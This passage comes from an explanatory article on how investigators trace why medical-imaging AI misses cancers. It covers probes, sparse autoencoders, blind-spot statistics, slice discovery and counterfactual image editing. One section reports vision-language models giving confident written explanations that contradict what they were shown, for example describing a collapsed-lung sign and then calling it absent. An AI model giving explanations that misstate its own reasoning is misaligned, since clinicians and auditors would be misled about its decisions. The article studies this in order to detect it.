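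Lung nodules, by contrast, may have left almost no usable trace inside HuatuoGPT and Qwen. Of 432 X-rays with a nodule, HuatuoGPT detected the nodule in one and Qwen in about five, and probes for nodules scored only 0.54 and 0.55, barely better than guessing. When the researchers required a one-word reply, HuatuoGPT answered "yes" for 79% of the nodule cases, but its false alarms rose by about as much. This evidence is weak, because Lingshu detected 54% of the nodules even though its probe scored only 0.62.

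A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the network may hold it in a form that a simple classifier can't read. In an example from *MedProb* (2026), a model correctly said an image showed lung tissue, but the probe got the same question wrong.

### One invented miss and two tools

Suppose a research network gives a 14 mm spiculated mass a score of 4 out of 100. Four of five radiologists flagged the mass in a blind reading, and the technical checks found no fault.

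The developer starts with occlusion. Filling in the mass leaves the score at 4, and filling in similar areas elsewhere changes it by less than a point, so the mass had no measurable effect on the score. Lowering the threshold slightly would therefore be the wrong remedy, because any new mark would be a response to something else. But the developer still doesn't know whether the mass had an effect inside the model that didn't reach the score.

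The developer then trains a probe to detect masses from a late layer, using other women's mammograms. In new cases, it detects a mass in 60% of images that contain one and 15% of those that don't. It also detects one in the missed case, but this result alone is weak evidence because of the 15% false positive rate. The developer then runs the probe on the copy with the mass filled in, and it detects no mass. Information about the mass had probably reached that layer, and the network lost it or did not use it between there and the score.

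The table shows what each combination of results would suggest.

| Effect of filling in the mass | Probe result changes | Probe result stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Score falls** | The mass registered and counted, but too little | The mass counted, in a form this probe can't read |
| **Score stays the same** | The mass registered but did not affect the score | There is no evidence of a trace, though the probe may have missed one |

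Neither tool explains why the late layers did not respond to this mass, or shows whether they would respond to a similar one. Investigators can test a suspected reason by changing the lesion in controlled ways or by generating images with and without it, as a later section explains.

### Named concepts and sparse features

Some developers build the explanation into the network. One kind of concept model first rates named findings, such as "mass" or "spiculated edge", and then calculates the cancer score from those ratings. If the model rated a missed cancer 0.9 for "mass" and 0.1 for "spiculated edge", the investigator would know that it had detected the lump but not the lines around it. Other designs compare parts of the image with learned examples, called prototypes, or measure how much the two breasts differ at each location. Six of the 14 studies that Pesapane and colleagues reviewed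 used some kind of built-in explanation.

These designs are better than heatmaps for investigating a miss, because they produce intermediate ratings even when the final score is low. But a rating labelled "spiculated edge" may respond to something else that often accompanies such edges. A design meant to be interpretable doesn't guarantee a correct location either. GLAM, one of the systems that Pertuz and colleagues tested, was designed to focus on small regions, but its median overlap with the cancers was only 10.8%. An investigator also can't add named concepts to a finished product and assume that they describe how the original network reached its score.

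A sparse autoencoder works on an existing network. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the internal numbers as a much longer list, most of which is zero for any given image. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will correspond to one recognisable thing. Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, applied the method to Mammo-CLIP, a network trained on mammograms and their written reports. For the internal numbers *x* at one position in the image, training minimises

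‖*W*<sub>dec</sub> *φ*(*W*<sub>enc</sub> *x*) − *x*‖² + *λ* ‖*φ*(*W*<sub>enc</sub> *x*)‖₁.

The encoder *W*<sub>enc</sub> turns 2,048 numbers into 16,384 features, and *φ* sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder *W*<sub>dec</sub> then estimates the original numbers from these features. The first term penalises errors in the estimates, and the second penalises having many active features. *λ* sets the weight of the second penalty.

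Nakka ranked the features by how active they were in images with a mass or suspicious calcifications. Keeping only about ten of them nearly restored the network's accuracy in several tests, and switching off more than ten of the top features sharply reduced it. These results are stronger evidence than a probe provides, because they show that the network's output depends on those features. In one example with calcifications, seven of the top ten features were active in the area radiologists had marked.

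For a missed mass, a developer could check whether the autoencoder's usual mass features were active over the lesion. If they were, the network registered the lesion. If not, the network may have missed it, or the autoencoder may have no feature for that kind of mass, which is most likely with rare lesions. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, found that ten features could recover up to 87.8% of a network's performance on other tasks, but those ten may leave out the information needed for unusual cases.

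Nakka also found a feature that responded to the background whether or not calcifications were present, and took this as evidence that the network partly relies on irrelevant areas. But Nakka switched features off only in groups, so the experiment doesn't show that this feature affected any decision. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats features as hypotheses to test by changing them, which seems the right approach here.

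### Written explanations

Users can ask a vision-language model why it reported no cancer. The answer is easy to read, but it is another output of the model and may not describe how the model reached its decision. On X-rays with a pneumothorax, HuatuoGPT often wrote that the lungs were well expanded. Qwen described the sign of a collapsed lung and then reported it as absent. Neither model's explanations included any doubt, so a reader would conclude that the model had checked the right place and found nothing.

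Changing the image is a better test than asking the model more questions. Kale and Bajwa replaced each X-ray with another patient's that had the opposite label, and separately made slight changes that should not affect the diagnosis. Their measure of whether a model uses the image is

P(answer changes | opposite image) − P(answer changes | slight alteration).

Across seven findings, the value was 0.46 for Lingshu and 0.42 for MedGemma, but only 0.09 for HuatuoGPT and 0.08 for Qwen. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used a similar swap on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Four systems did use the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when it was replaced with one that had the opposite label.

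Other tests check the explanation itself. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) counts the claims in a model's written reasoning that remain when the image is removed. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes an object from an everyday photograph and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the object. With a missed cancer, an investigator could replace the lesion with normal-looking tissue and question the model again. If the model gives the same explanation for both images, the explanation doesn't show why it missed the lesion.

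### The dispute over explaining single decisions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that doctors should not use current explanation tools to judge a network's individual decisions. A heatmap shows where in the image the network responded but not what it responded to. In one chest X-ray they discuss, the network could have responded to signs of pneumonia, the edge of the heart or a texture produced by the X-ray machine, all within the highlighted area. People tend to assume the network used whatever they would have used. The explanation can also be wrong, which adds a second source of error.

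They would rather see thorough testing in many different populations, including randomised trials. They point out that medicine already relies on such testing for treatments nobody fully understands, such as paracetamol.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, revisit criticisms of this kind and, as their title indicates, defend a role for explanations. The two sides partly agree. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations help developers and auditors find faults, especially when they examine many cases together. For example, heatmaps helped reveal the surgical-ink shortcut in skin cancer software. *Bilateral-Asymmetry-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning for Breast Cancer Classification on Chest CT* similarly treats its own Grad-CAM maps as a way to audit the model, not to locate lesions.

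Unlike a doctor deciding whether to trust a result, someone investigating a confirmed miss already knows from the biopsy that the software was wrong. A heatmap can still give them false confidence about the cause. For example, an investigator who suspects breast density will readily take a blank map over dense tissue as proof. Writing down beforehand which result would count against the suspected cause gives some protection.

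Validation measures how often a system fails but doesn't explain why, so it can't replace explanation tools. But a tool's result for a single miss is best treated as a reason to run a further test. The developer in the worked example could not have narrowed the fault to the late layers from a heatmap alone, and did so only by altering the image and running both tools again.

There is little evidence on whether explanations help radiologists notice the software's mistakes. None of the 14 mammography studies that Pesapane and colleagues reviewed tested this with readers. Ghassemi and her co-authors cite research from other settings in which explanations made people worse at spotting serious errors. In the Milan experiment described earlier, by contrast, highlighting the areas behind the AI's rating made radiologists less likely to follow wrong advice. But the researchers had altered the AI's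 suspicion ratings, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the software misses a cancer and has nothing to highlight.

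## Telling a blind spot from a chance miss

Explanation tools can suggest why the software gave one cancer a low score, but not whether it will do the same with similar cancers. To find that out, the investigator needs other cases and an estimate of how many cancers the software would miss even without a blind spot.

### How many human-caught misses to expect

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each find 85% of cancers, and their errors are independent, so a cancer that one of them misses is no harder than average for the other. The share of cancers that the radiologist catches and the AI misses is then

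0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275,

or 12.75%. The AI alone catches another 12.75%, both catch 72.25%, and both miss 2.25%. A programme with 80 cancers would have about ten human-caught misses, even if the software had no particular weakness. The radiologist would also have caught 85% of all the cancers the AI missed. Human-caught misses therefore don't prove that there is a blind spot, even when there are several of them.

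Faint cancers are hard for both AI and radiologists to see, so radiologists catch fewer of the AI's misses than they would if the errors were independent. In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, the radiologists found 243 of the 454 cancers and the AI missed 183. With independent errors, the radiologists would have caught about 98 of the AI's misses (243 × 183 / 454), and both would have missed 85 cancers. Instead, the radiologists caught 38 and both missed 145. The 38 may slightly overstate how many the radiologists would have caught from the mammograms alone, because they also had ultrasound scans, which may have directed their attention to some of these cancers.

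### Whether both fail on the same cancers

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, put this comparison into a single number called error consistency. If two readers have sensitivities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the agreement expected by chance is

*c*<sub>exp</sub> = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂),

which is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. With *c*<sub>obs</sub> as the observed agreement, error consistency is

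*κ* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

A value of 1 means the readers miss exactly the same cancers, and 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance. A negative value means they tend to miss different cancers.

In the survivors study, the AI's sensitivity was 0.597 and the radiologists' was 0.535. Expected agreement is 0.597 × 0.535 + 0.403 × 0.465 = 0.507. The AI and the radiologists agreed on 350 of the 454 cancers (0.771), so error consistency is (0.771 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507), or about 0.54.

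*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets *κ* for two equally accurate readers as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the same level of agreement. The AI and the radiologists therefore agreed about as much as if one had copied the other on just over half of the cancers. Cancers that are obvious to both or invisible to both have this effect without any copying.

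A fairly high value doesn't show that the software and the radiologists look for the same things. Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on the mixed shape-and-texture pictures described earlier. The value averaged 0.33 between two people and about 0.07 between a person and a standard network, and they concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes such low values at least partly to differences in accuracy. When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to later results of this kind, the gap between people and networks held up, but many of the differences between networks did not.

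Error consistency is also a poor detector of blind spots. If a new weakness made the software miss ten of the 205 cancers that both it and the radiologists had found in the survivors study, error consistency would fall only from 0.54 to 0.49. According to Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide even with 400 cases, so nobody could distinguish this fall from noise. They recommend at least 1,000 cases and an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%.

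Many screening studies can't use *κ*. If a study counts only the cancers that radiologists found, as in Malmö and in Derby and Burton, the radiologists have a perfect score and *κ* is 0 however well the software performs. An investigator who suspects a blind spot has to look at a particular kind of case instead.

### Testing one suspected subgroup

Suppose the software misses a cancer that appears as architectural distortion beneath the nipple. The investigator finds 12 cancers of this kind in the records, including the first one, and the software missed five of them. Its overall miss rate is 14%, the same as in the Korea University study, so the expected number of misses is 1.7. The probability of five or more is

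P(*X* ≥ 5) = Σ<sub>k=5…12</sub> C(12, *k*) × 0.14<sup>k</sup> × 0.86<sup>12−k</sup> ≈ 0.018,

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 12.

A probability of 0.018 would be fairly strong evidence if the investigator had decided in advance to test only this subgroup. But investigators often try many subgroups, such as lesion types, positions, age groups and machines. If they search 20 independent subgroups of 12 cancers each, the chance that at least one has five or more misses is

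1 − (1 − 0.018)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.30,

even if the software has no blind spot. This is the problem of multiple comparisons. A simple correction divides the usual cutoff of 0.05 by the number of subgroups, which gives 0.0025 for 20. Six misses out of 12 would not be enough to meet it (0.0033), but seven would be. The count has to include every subgroup that the investigator looked at and dropped.

In the survivors study, for example, researchers compared cancers found by the AI alone, by radiologists alone and by both on six features, including breast density, age and tumour type. Only the type of earlier surgery differed significantly (*p* = 0.025). If none of the six features mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value that low would be about 14%. The type of earlier surgery is therefore a plausible cause of misses, but the study doesn't establish it as one.

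The investigator also has to leave out the case that started the search. Nobody would have looked at this kind of lesion if the AI hadn't missed that cancer, so the miss can't count as evidence for the pattern it suggested. The other 11 cancers include four misses, and the probability of four or more by chance is 0.056. The excluded case is still worth studying individually.

### Matching for size and visibility

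The 14% baseline may be too low for these cancers. If all the cancers in the suspected subgroup are small, a fairer baseline is the miss rate for cancers of 2 cm or less, which was about 18% in the Korea University data. The table shows how much using 18% weakens the evidence.

| Cancers counted | Misses | Baseline miss rate | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 5 | 14% | 0.018 |
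| Without the triggering case | 4 of 11 | 14% | 0.056 |
| Without the triggering case, all small | 4 of 11 | 18% | 0.12 |

A result that seemed unlikely to be chance now looks fairly ordinary, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. Differences in cancer size can easily mislead in this way. In the study by van Winkel and colleagues, the cancers AI missed were less than half as large as those radiologists missed, so almost any feature common in small cancers could appear to explain the AI's misses.

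A better method is to pair each cancer in the suspected subgroup with one that lacks the suspected feature but is otherwise similar. For an 11 mm distortion in a dense breast, the match might be a mass of 9 to 13 mm in the same density category, imaged on the same type of machine and scored by the same software version. The investigator should choose the matches without knowing their AI scores.

Visibility is harder to match than size. Oakden-Rayner writes that researchers have done little work on how a feature's conspicuousness affects medical imaging AI. One practical measure of visibility is the share of radiologists who flag the cancer in the blind reading described in the section on confirming the miss. If four of five flag the distortion, its match should be a cancer that about four of five also flag. This removes much of the difficulty that the software shares with radiologists, so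 what remains is closer to a weakness specific to the software.

Both groups must also come from the same source. If the investigator takes the distortions from a list of cancers that the software missed and radiologists caught, but takes the matched cancers from all those diagnosed at the hospital, the software will have missed every distortion because of how the cases were selected. The investigator should select cancers by their appearance and only then look up the software's scores.

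### How many new cancers a confirmation needs

The first set of cases can only suggest a pattern. An investigator who tries several definitions, such as distortion beneath the nipple, distortion in dense tissue or distortion of under 15 mm, will choose the one that best fits the misses in that set. Some of that fit is due to chance and won't recur. The remedy is to write down the definition and the expected result, then test them on cancers that weren't used to choose the definition. These could come from later years or another hospital using the same software version.

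The number needed depends mainly on how large the weakness is. The table gives approximate numbers for an 80% chance of detecting a weakness at the usual 5% significance level, assuming a 14% miss rate for comparable cancers.

| True miss rate in the subgroup | Cancers needed if the 14% is known exactly | Cancers needed in each of two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 215 | 460 |
| 28% | 60 | 130 |
| 42% | 20 | 40 |

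The last column applies when the investigator must also use a second group to estimate the miss rate for comparable cancers. Its figures are calculated as if the two groups were separate samples, and can be somewhat lower if the groups are closely matched.

A large hospital can therefore detect a severe weakness, but usually not a moderate one. If the suspected type of lesion makes up one in 20 breast cancers, and screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, collecting 60 cancers of this type would take about 200,000 examinations. This is a strong reason for hospitals to pool their cases.

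Small samples also make it easy to dismiss a real blind spot. With the 11 remaining cancers in the example, the investigator would need at least five misses for a convincing result. If the true miss rate were 28%, twice the baseline, they would see that many only about one time in six.

### Cancers in women with earlier breast surgery

The finding about earlier surgery shows how hard such a suspicion is to test. In the survivors study, the AI missed 26 of the 134 cancers (19%) that radiologists found in women who had kept the first affected breast after surgery, and 12 of the 109 (11%) they found in women who had had a mastectomy. Considered alone, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the type of surgery had no effect. The researchers suggest that scars on the images may have interfered with software developed for the general population.

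Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, studied 24,427 screening examinations from a new group of women at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. This is only a loose test of the same idea, because they used a different product, Transpara 1.7.4-A, and counted any earlier breast surgery, including implants and reductions. They also looked at women with biopsy clips, small markers left in the breast after a biopsy. The table shows how many cancers the software rated as intermediate or elevated risk.

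| Group | Cancers | Flagged | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier surgery | 21 | 19 | 90.5% (71.1% to 97.3%) |
| Biopsy clip only | 20 | 18 | 90.0% (69.9% to 97.2%) |
| Neither | 164 | 151 | 92.1% (86.9% to 95.3%) |

Ambinder and colleagues conclude that sensitivity was preserved after surgery. The sensitivities are similar, but with only 21 cancers, the true miss rate after surgery could be from about 3% to 29%. The software missed 7.9% of cancers in women with neither surgery nor clips, so the study can't rule out a miss rate more than three times as high after surgery. The researchers would need about 110 cancers in the surgery group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling, which would take around three years at this study's rate of three a month.

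There is even less evidence on cancers that the software missed and radiologists caught. The software gave low scores to only two cancers in the surgery group, and the published rates imply that radiologists caught one of them.

Across the three groups, radiologists who could see the AI's output missed 18 cancers, which appeared within a year of a negative examination. This is not a count of AI misses. The software had given low scores to eight of the 18 and had marked the right place in only three (17%, with a confidence interval of about 6% to 39%). That interval is too wide to show whether the software usually fails on the cancers that radiologists overlook.

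The result for false alarms was much clearer because the surgery group included 2,626 women without cancer. Among women without cancer, the software rated 5.9% of those who had had surgery as elevated risk, compared with 2.7% of those with neither surgery nor clips. Some of the marks were on scars or clips. The software marks at most two findings per view, so Ambinder and colleagues suggest that marking these harmless spots could leave a cancer unmarked. The software marked the cancer itself in 17 of the 21 cases after surgery (81%) and in 142 of the 164 with neither surgery nor clips (87%), but again the difference could easily be chance.

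### When nobody has a name for the subgroup

Surgery is easy to test because it appears in the woman's records, but many other features don't. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem called hidden stratification, in which a system does well on a broad label as a whole while failing on one of the kinds of case that the label conceals. A "lung cancer" label, for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and near its edge, and a system can fail on one of these kinds.

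The most direct way to look for a blind spot is to divide the label into subtypes before checking the results. Researchers testing hip fracture software did this for 643 fractures. Overall sensitivity was 98.1%, but it was 91.1% for one less common type and 90.0% for the 38 fractures classed as subtle. The last result may reflect difficulty more than a blind spot, because subtle fractures are hard for people to detect too. This approach works only for subtypes that someone thinks of in advance.

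A radiologist can also sort the errors and look for a pattern. In the same study, a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained to detect pneumothorax on chest X-rays. Many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the shortcut described earlier. A radiologist then checked every pneumothorax in the test set for a drain, including those the network had detected. The network's area under the curve was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. Patients without a drain are often still untreated, so the network did worse on the patients for whom a miss would be more dangerous.

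The second step, labelling all the cases, was essential because a radiologist who looks only at missed cancers can't tell whether a feature is more common among them than among cancers generally. For breast screening, it would be better to mix missed and detected cancers and ask the radiologist to sort them by appearance without knowing the scores. A rare subtype could still go unnoticed if it appears only once or twice.

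The third approach uses an algorithm to group similar cases and then looks for groups with many errors. It may find patterns that neither the records nor the radiologist suggest. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures don't always match the patient and image details available to developers.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple algorithm to group X-rays by the numbers in a late layer of the network. This worked well for pneumothorax, where the groups largely matched the radiologist's finding. Only 17% of the cases in the group with many errors had a chest drain, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. The algorithm did poorly on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands. The network was much better at detecting metal implants than worn joints, but the algorithm hardly separated the two, with implants in 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error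 group.

### How one discovery algorithm works

*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) presents a more elaborate version for chest X-rays. The method needs the classifier's outputs but not its internal values, so an outside investigator could use it on a commercial product.

1. A separate network, trained on medical images and text, turns each X-ray into a list of numbers. It can do the same with the radiology report and with details from the image file, such as the view. The algorithm joins these lists and compresses them into a shorter one, *u*.
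2. The algorithm adds the correct label, *y*, and the classifier's answer, *ŷ*.
3. It sorts the cases into up to five groups whose members resemble one another and have similar labels and answers. To do this, it looks for the groups *S* that maximise

   Σ<sub>i</sub> log Σ<sub>j</sub> P(*S*<sub>j</sub>) P(*u*<sub>i</sub> | *S*<sub>j</sub>) [P(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *S*<sub>j</sub>) P(*ŷ*<sub>i</sub> | *S*<sub>j</sub>)]<sup>γ</sup>.

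A larger *γ* gives more weight to the pattern of errors and less to the resemblance between cases. The researchers set it to 10.
4. For a group with many errors, it compares the words in the reports with the words in reports for correctly classified cases of the same class. Words that are much more common among the errors become candidate descriptions.
5. It checks whether each candidate word also fits the images in the failing group better than it fits the correctly classified images.

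To test the algorithm, Liu and colleagues deliberately trained classifiers to fail. One learned to associate tubes and other devices with the absence of a pneumothorax. Another was trained to detect enlarged hearts with very few side-view X-rays of them. A third was trained on frontal X-rays in which 30% of the abnormal cases were mislabeled. The researchers repeated each test 100 times with different samples.

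They scored the algorithm by counting how many of the ten cases that best fitted a group had the planted feature. The baseline in the table is the share of all the classifier's errors that had this feature.

| Information used | Devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Images only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Images and file details | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
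| Reports and file details | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| File details only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

The algorithm was most useful for the rare side views. When it used images alone, about six of the ten cases had the planted feature, twice the baseline. It did even better with file details, but those already recorded the view, so this was an easy test. With wrong labels, it did no better than the baseline using images alone, and more than half of the runs using file details alone produced no valid group.

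Even these results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. Each test set contained 300 X-rays, 20% of them from the failing subgroup, which is a far higher share than a rare blind spot would make up. The researchers also reported the best of the five groups in each run, which they could identify because they had created the failure themselves. An investigator would have to examine all five without knowing which, if any, reflected a real failure.

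The candidate words were often informative. The algorithm produced "tube" and "line" for the devices and "lateral" for the side views. For the wrong labels it produced "portable", because staff usually take portable X-rays from the front. A researcher who didn't already know the cause might have blamed the portable machines instead of the incorrect labels on frontal images.

For missed cancers, radiology reports could introduce a similar error. If the AI missed a cancer but the radiologist caught it, the report usually describes the lesion, while a report on a cancer that both missed describes nothing suspicious. The algorithm might then separate the cases by what the radiologist saw rather than by how the cancers look. Pathology reports or new descriptions by readers who don't know the outcome would be safer.

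### Groups that may not be blind spots

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a related algorithm but, as a safeguard, formed the groups on one set of images and measured performance on another. On chest X-rays, a classifier for enlarged hearts was right about 90% of the time in most of the 15 groups, but less than 60% in some. Dividing the patients by recorded features, such as age and sex, didn't reveal a gap that large.

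The poorly performing groups may be real, but they did not match the recorded features well, and nobody could say what they had in common. In a separate test with two planted artefacts, the algorithm found the groups with those artefacts but also produced a group that matched neither. That extra group might reflect an unknown weakness in the classifier or be a false lead.

A high error rate can also come mostly from false alarms rather than missed cancers. Bissoto and colleagues found a group of 738 photographs of skin lesions that the classifier got right only 5% of the time. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so nearly all of the roughly 700 errors must have been false alarms. An investigation of missed cancers should therefore run the grouping algorithm on cancers only, though this leaves far fewer cases to work with.

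In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) looked for failures related to the image itself rather than the disease. The researchers, who work for the company AZmed, measured how much fine and coarse detail each chest X-ray contained and grouped X-rays with similar profiles. They also made random groups of the same sizes with the same mix of healthy and sick patients. Performance varied more between the real groups than between the random ones, in some tests nearly twice as much. The random groups are a valuable control because small groups differ somewhat by chance.

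This method might help find problems like the one in Aberdeen, where a machine update changed the images. But the X-rays in this comparison came from four datasets, so the groups may partly reflect which hospital the images came from. The researchers also combined all groups of fewer than ten images into one leftover group. The AI often performed much worse than average on this group, but on a Spanish dataset it performed better than average for two of the three findings. Because the results varied between datasets, this group can't yet be called a blind spot.

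None of these algorithms was tested on missed breast cancers. A small cancer takes up so little of a mammogram that a summary of the whole image might mainly describe the breast and the machine. Cropped images of the lesions, with some surrounding tissue, would probably work better. *CB-SLICE* (2026) favours compact groups whose members share the same kind of failure, since a larger group can hide several distinct kinds. Compact groups are easier to describe, but each contains fewer cases for a statistical test.

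### A rule for calling something a blind spot

Computer scientists usually define a failing group by comparing it with everyone else. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), a group qualifies if its average error exceeds that of the whole population by a set margin and its members are similar enough to interpret. That definition makes no allowance for difficulty, so an investigation of human-caught misses needs a stricter rule, with three conditions:

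- **The group is describable.** Radiologists who don't know the AI scores can decide which new cases belong to it, and they mostly agree.
- **The excess of misses recurs in new data.** The new cases played no part in finding the pattern, and the investigator fixed the definition and the threshold beforehand.
- **Difficulty doesn't explain the excess.** The software misses these cancers clearly more often than others of similar size and visibility.

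Earlier breast surgery meets the first condition but not yet the others. Plusman's software tended to miss large lung masses on CT, which comes closer to meeting all the conditions, but this pattern still needs to be tested on new scans.

A real blind spot can fail the test if the new sample contains too few suitable cancers. If the sample contains 150 and the AI misses them as often as it misses comparable cases, a large blind spot of that kind is unlikely. If it contains only ten, the cause of the original miss remains unknown, and the investigator should keep the same definition of the suspected pattern and add new cases as they appear.

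## Experiments that test a suspected cause

New cases can confirm that software often misses a certain kind of cancer, but they may not show which feature of those cancers is responsible. For example, cancers near the edge of the breast might also tend to appear as distortions or lie in denser tissue. An experiment can separate the effects of these features by changing one, keeping the rest of the image the same, and measuring the software's score again.

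Suppose a mammogram shows an architectural distortion in dense tissue at the edge of the breast. Both radiologists flagged it and a biopsy found invasive cancer, but the software scored the area 9 out of 100, well below its threshold of 40. The technical checks found no fault. Position, density or lesion type could plausibly explain the low score, and published cases don't clearly favour one. In the study by van Winkel and colleagues, radiologists reported a distortion in 12.4% of their readings of AI-missed cancers and 15.6% of their readings of human-missed ones. All scores for the edge distortion in this section are invented.

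### Editing the missed image

The quickest experiment uses the missed image itself. The investigator makes several copies, changes one feature in each and runs them all through the same software version. The control is a sham edit, in which the investigator cuts out the distortion and pastes it back in the same place with the same blending. The effect of an edit is then

effect = score after the edit − score after the sham edit.

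| Version of the image | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | |
| Sham edit | 11 | |
| Skin marker removed | 10 | −1 |
| Distortion moved to fatty tissue, still at the edge | 15 | +4 |
| Local contrast raised | 16 | +5 |
| Distortion moved to dense tissue in the centre | 41 | +30 |

If density were the main cause, moving the distortion to fatty tissue should have raised the score far more than it did. Position looks like the better explanation. The small effects mean little, because almost any change to an image can shift a network's score by a few points. Repeating each edit with the lesion a millimetre or two to one side would show how large these meaningless shifts usually are.

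Nobody seems to have published this experiment on a cancer that AI missed and radiologists caught, but a chest X-ray study shows how it can work. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested whether a classifier for pneumothorax relied on chest drains, the shortcut described earlier. They erased the collapsed lung from X-rays and left the drain in place, which gave them 628 images with a drain but no pneumothorax. The real test set had only 16 such images. The classifier was right on 93.3% of the real test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones, and it labelled the rest of the edited images as still having a pneumothorax.

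Flaws in the edited images might have caused the classifier's errors, so the researchers ran a second network on the same images. They had trained this network on different data to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain. Its accuracy fell much less, from 93.7% to 81.7%, so the flaws probably don't explain most of the first classifier's failure. An investigator can run the same check with another mammography product. If that product flags the distortion in every position, software can still detect the edited lesion.

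An edit can also change more than the investigator intended. When Pérez-García and colleagues used an older method to remove a pneumothorax, the drain disappeared too, because the image generator had learned that the two go together. Min, You and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*, warn that existing methods can alter signs of a patient's demographic group when only the disease should change. *RadEdit* reduces such unintended changes by using two masks, one for the area to change and one for the area to keep. For a missed cancer, the investigator would keep the lesion and remove the clip or marker. *PRISM* (2025) reports clean removal of medical devices from chest X-rays, but at 512 × 512 pixels, which is too coarse for much of the fine detail in a mammogram.

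Distortions are particularly hard to move because their lines will end abruptly at the edge of a pasted patch, whereas a mass has an outline to cut around. The investigator also has to move the lesion to matching positions on both views. Otherwise, a product that compares the views may lower the score because the positions don't match.

### Inserting lesions of graded size and visibility

Editing one image can explain only the miss in that image. To find out whether the software has the same difficulty in other women, the investigator can insert lesions of varying size and visibility into normal mammograms and plot the share the software flags against each property. The controls are the same mammograms without a lesion and with sham edits, which alter the image without adding a lesion.

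For calcifications, the insertion can be a simple calculation. *Predicting the quality of digital mammography from the perspective of detectability* uses

*I* = *I*₀ × (1 − *cM*),

where *I*₀ is the original value of a pixel in the raw image and *c* is the contrast of the lesion. *M* is 1 inside the lesion and 0 outside it. With a contrast of 8%, a pixel value of 1,000 becomes 920. The researchers chose 8% because it makes specks of about 0.2 mm hard to see.

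*Model‐based image restoration targeting higher‐dose digital mammography* shows how to vary a lesion's visibility in steps. The researchers inserted a cluster of calcifications into each of 100 clinical mammograms at contrasts from 20% down to 1%, keeping its position the same so that only the contrast differed between versions. They tested human readers, not AI, to find the contrast at which each began to miss the clusters.

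Testing both the software and radiologists on such a series would deal with the problem of matching cases for difficulty. Suppose radiologists detect half of the inserted lesions at a contrast of 5% in the centre of the breast and 6% at the edge, while the software needs 6% in the centre and 14% at the edge. The edge is slightly harder for radiologists but much harder for the software. If the required contrast had risen by the same amount for both, the edge would simply be a difficult place to find cancer.

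The weakness of this method is that the insertions may look unrealistic. The formula assumes raw data, but a hospital may have kept only the processed images that radiologists view, in which the same contrast can look different. *An automated toolbox for microcalcification cluster modeling for mammographic imaging* shows insertions in both kinds of image. Matching the two views is difficult here too. In *Impact of synthetic data on training a deep learning model*, researchers modelled calcifications separately for each view, so the clusters in the two views of a breast did not match. The mismatch did not matter for their network, which they trained on single images, but it could matter for a product that combines views.

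Researchers have come closest to this test in *MAM-E*, where they painted mass-like lesions into healthy mammograms and ran their own detection system on the images. A radiologist with 30 years' experience couldn't tell the project's fully synthetic mammograms from real ones, but no radiologist checked the painted lesions, so a low score for one might only mean that it doesn't look much like cancer.

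### The FDA's simulated mammograms

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) simulate the whole examination instead of painting on images. They build a digital breast out of fat, glandular tissue and other parts, grow or place a lesion in it, compress it and calculate how X-rays would pass through it to the detector, so they know the lesion's exact size and position. An earlier simulated trial gives the approach some support. In *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018) simulated 2,986 patients and found that tomosynthesis detected lesions better than ordinary mammography, which matched the result of a trial with human patients and radiologists.

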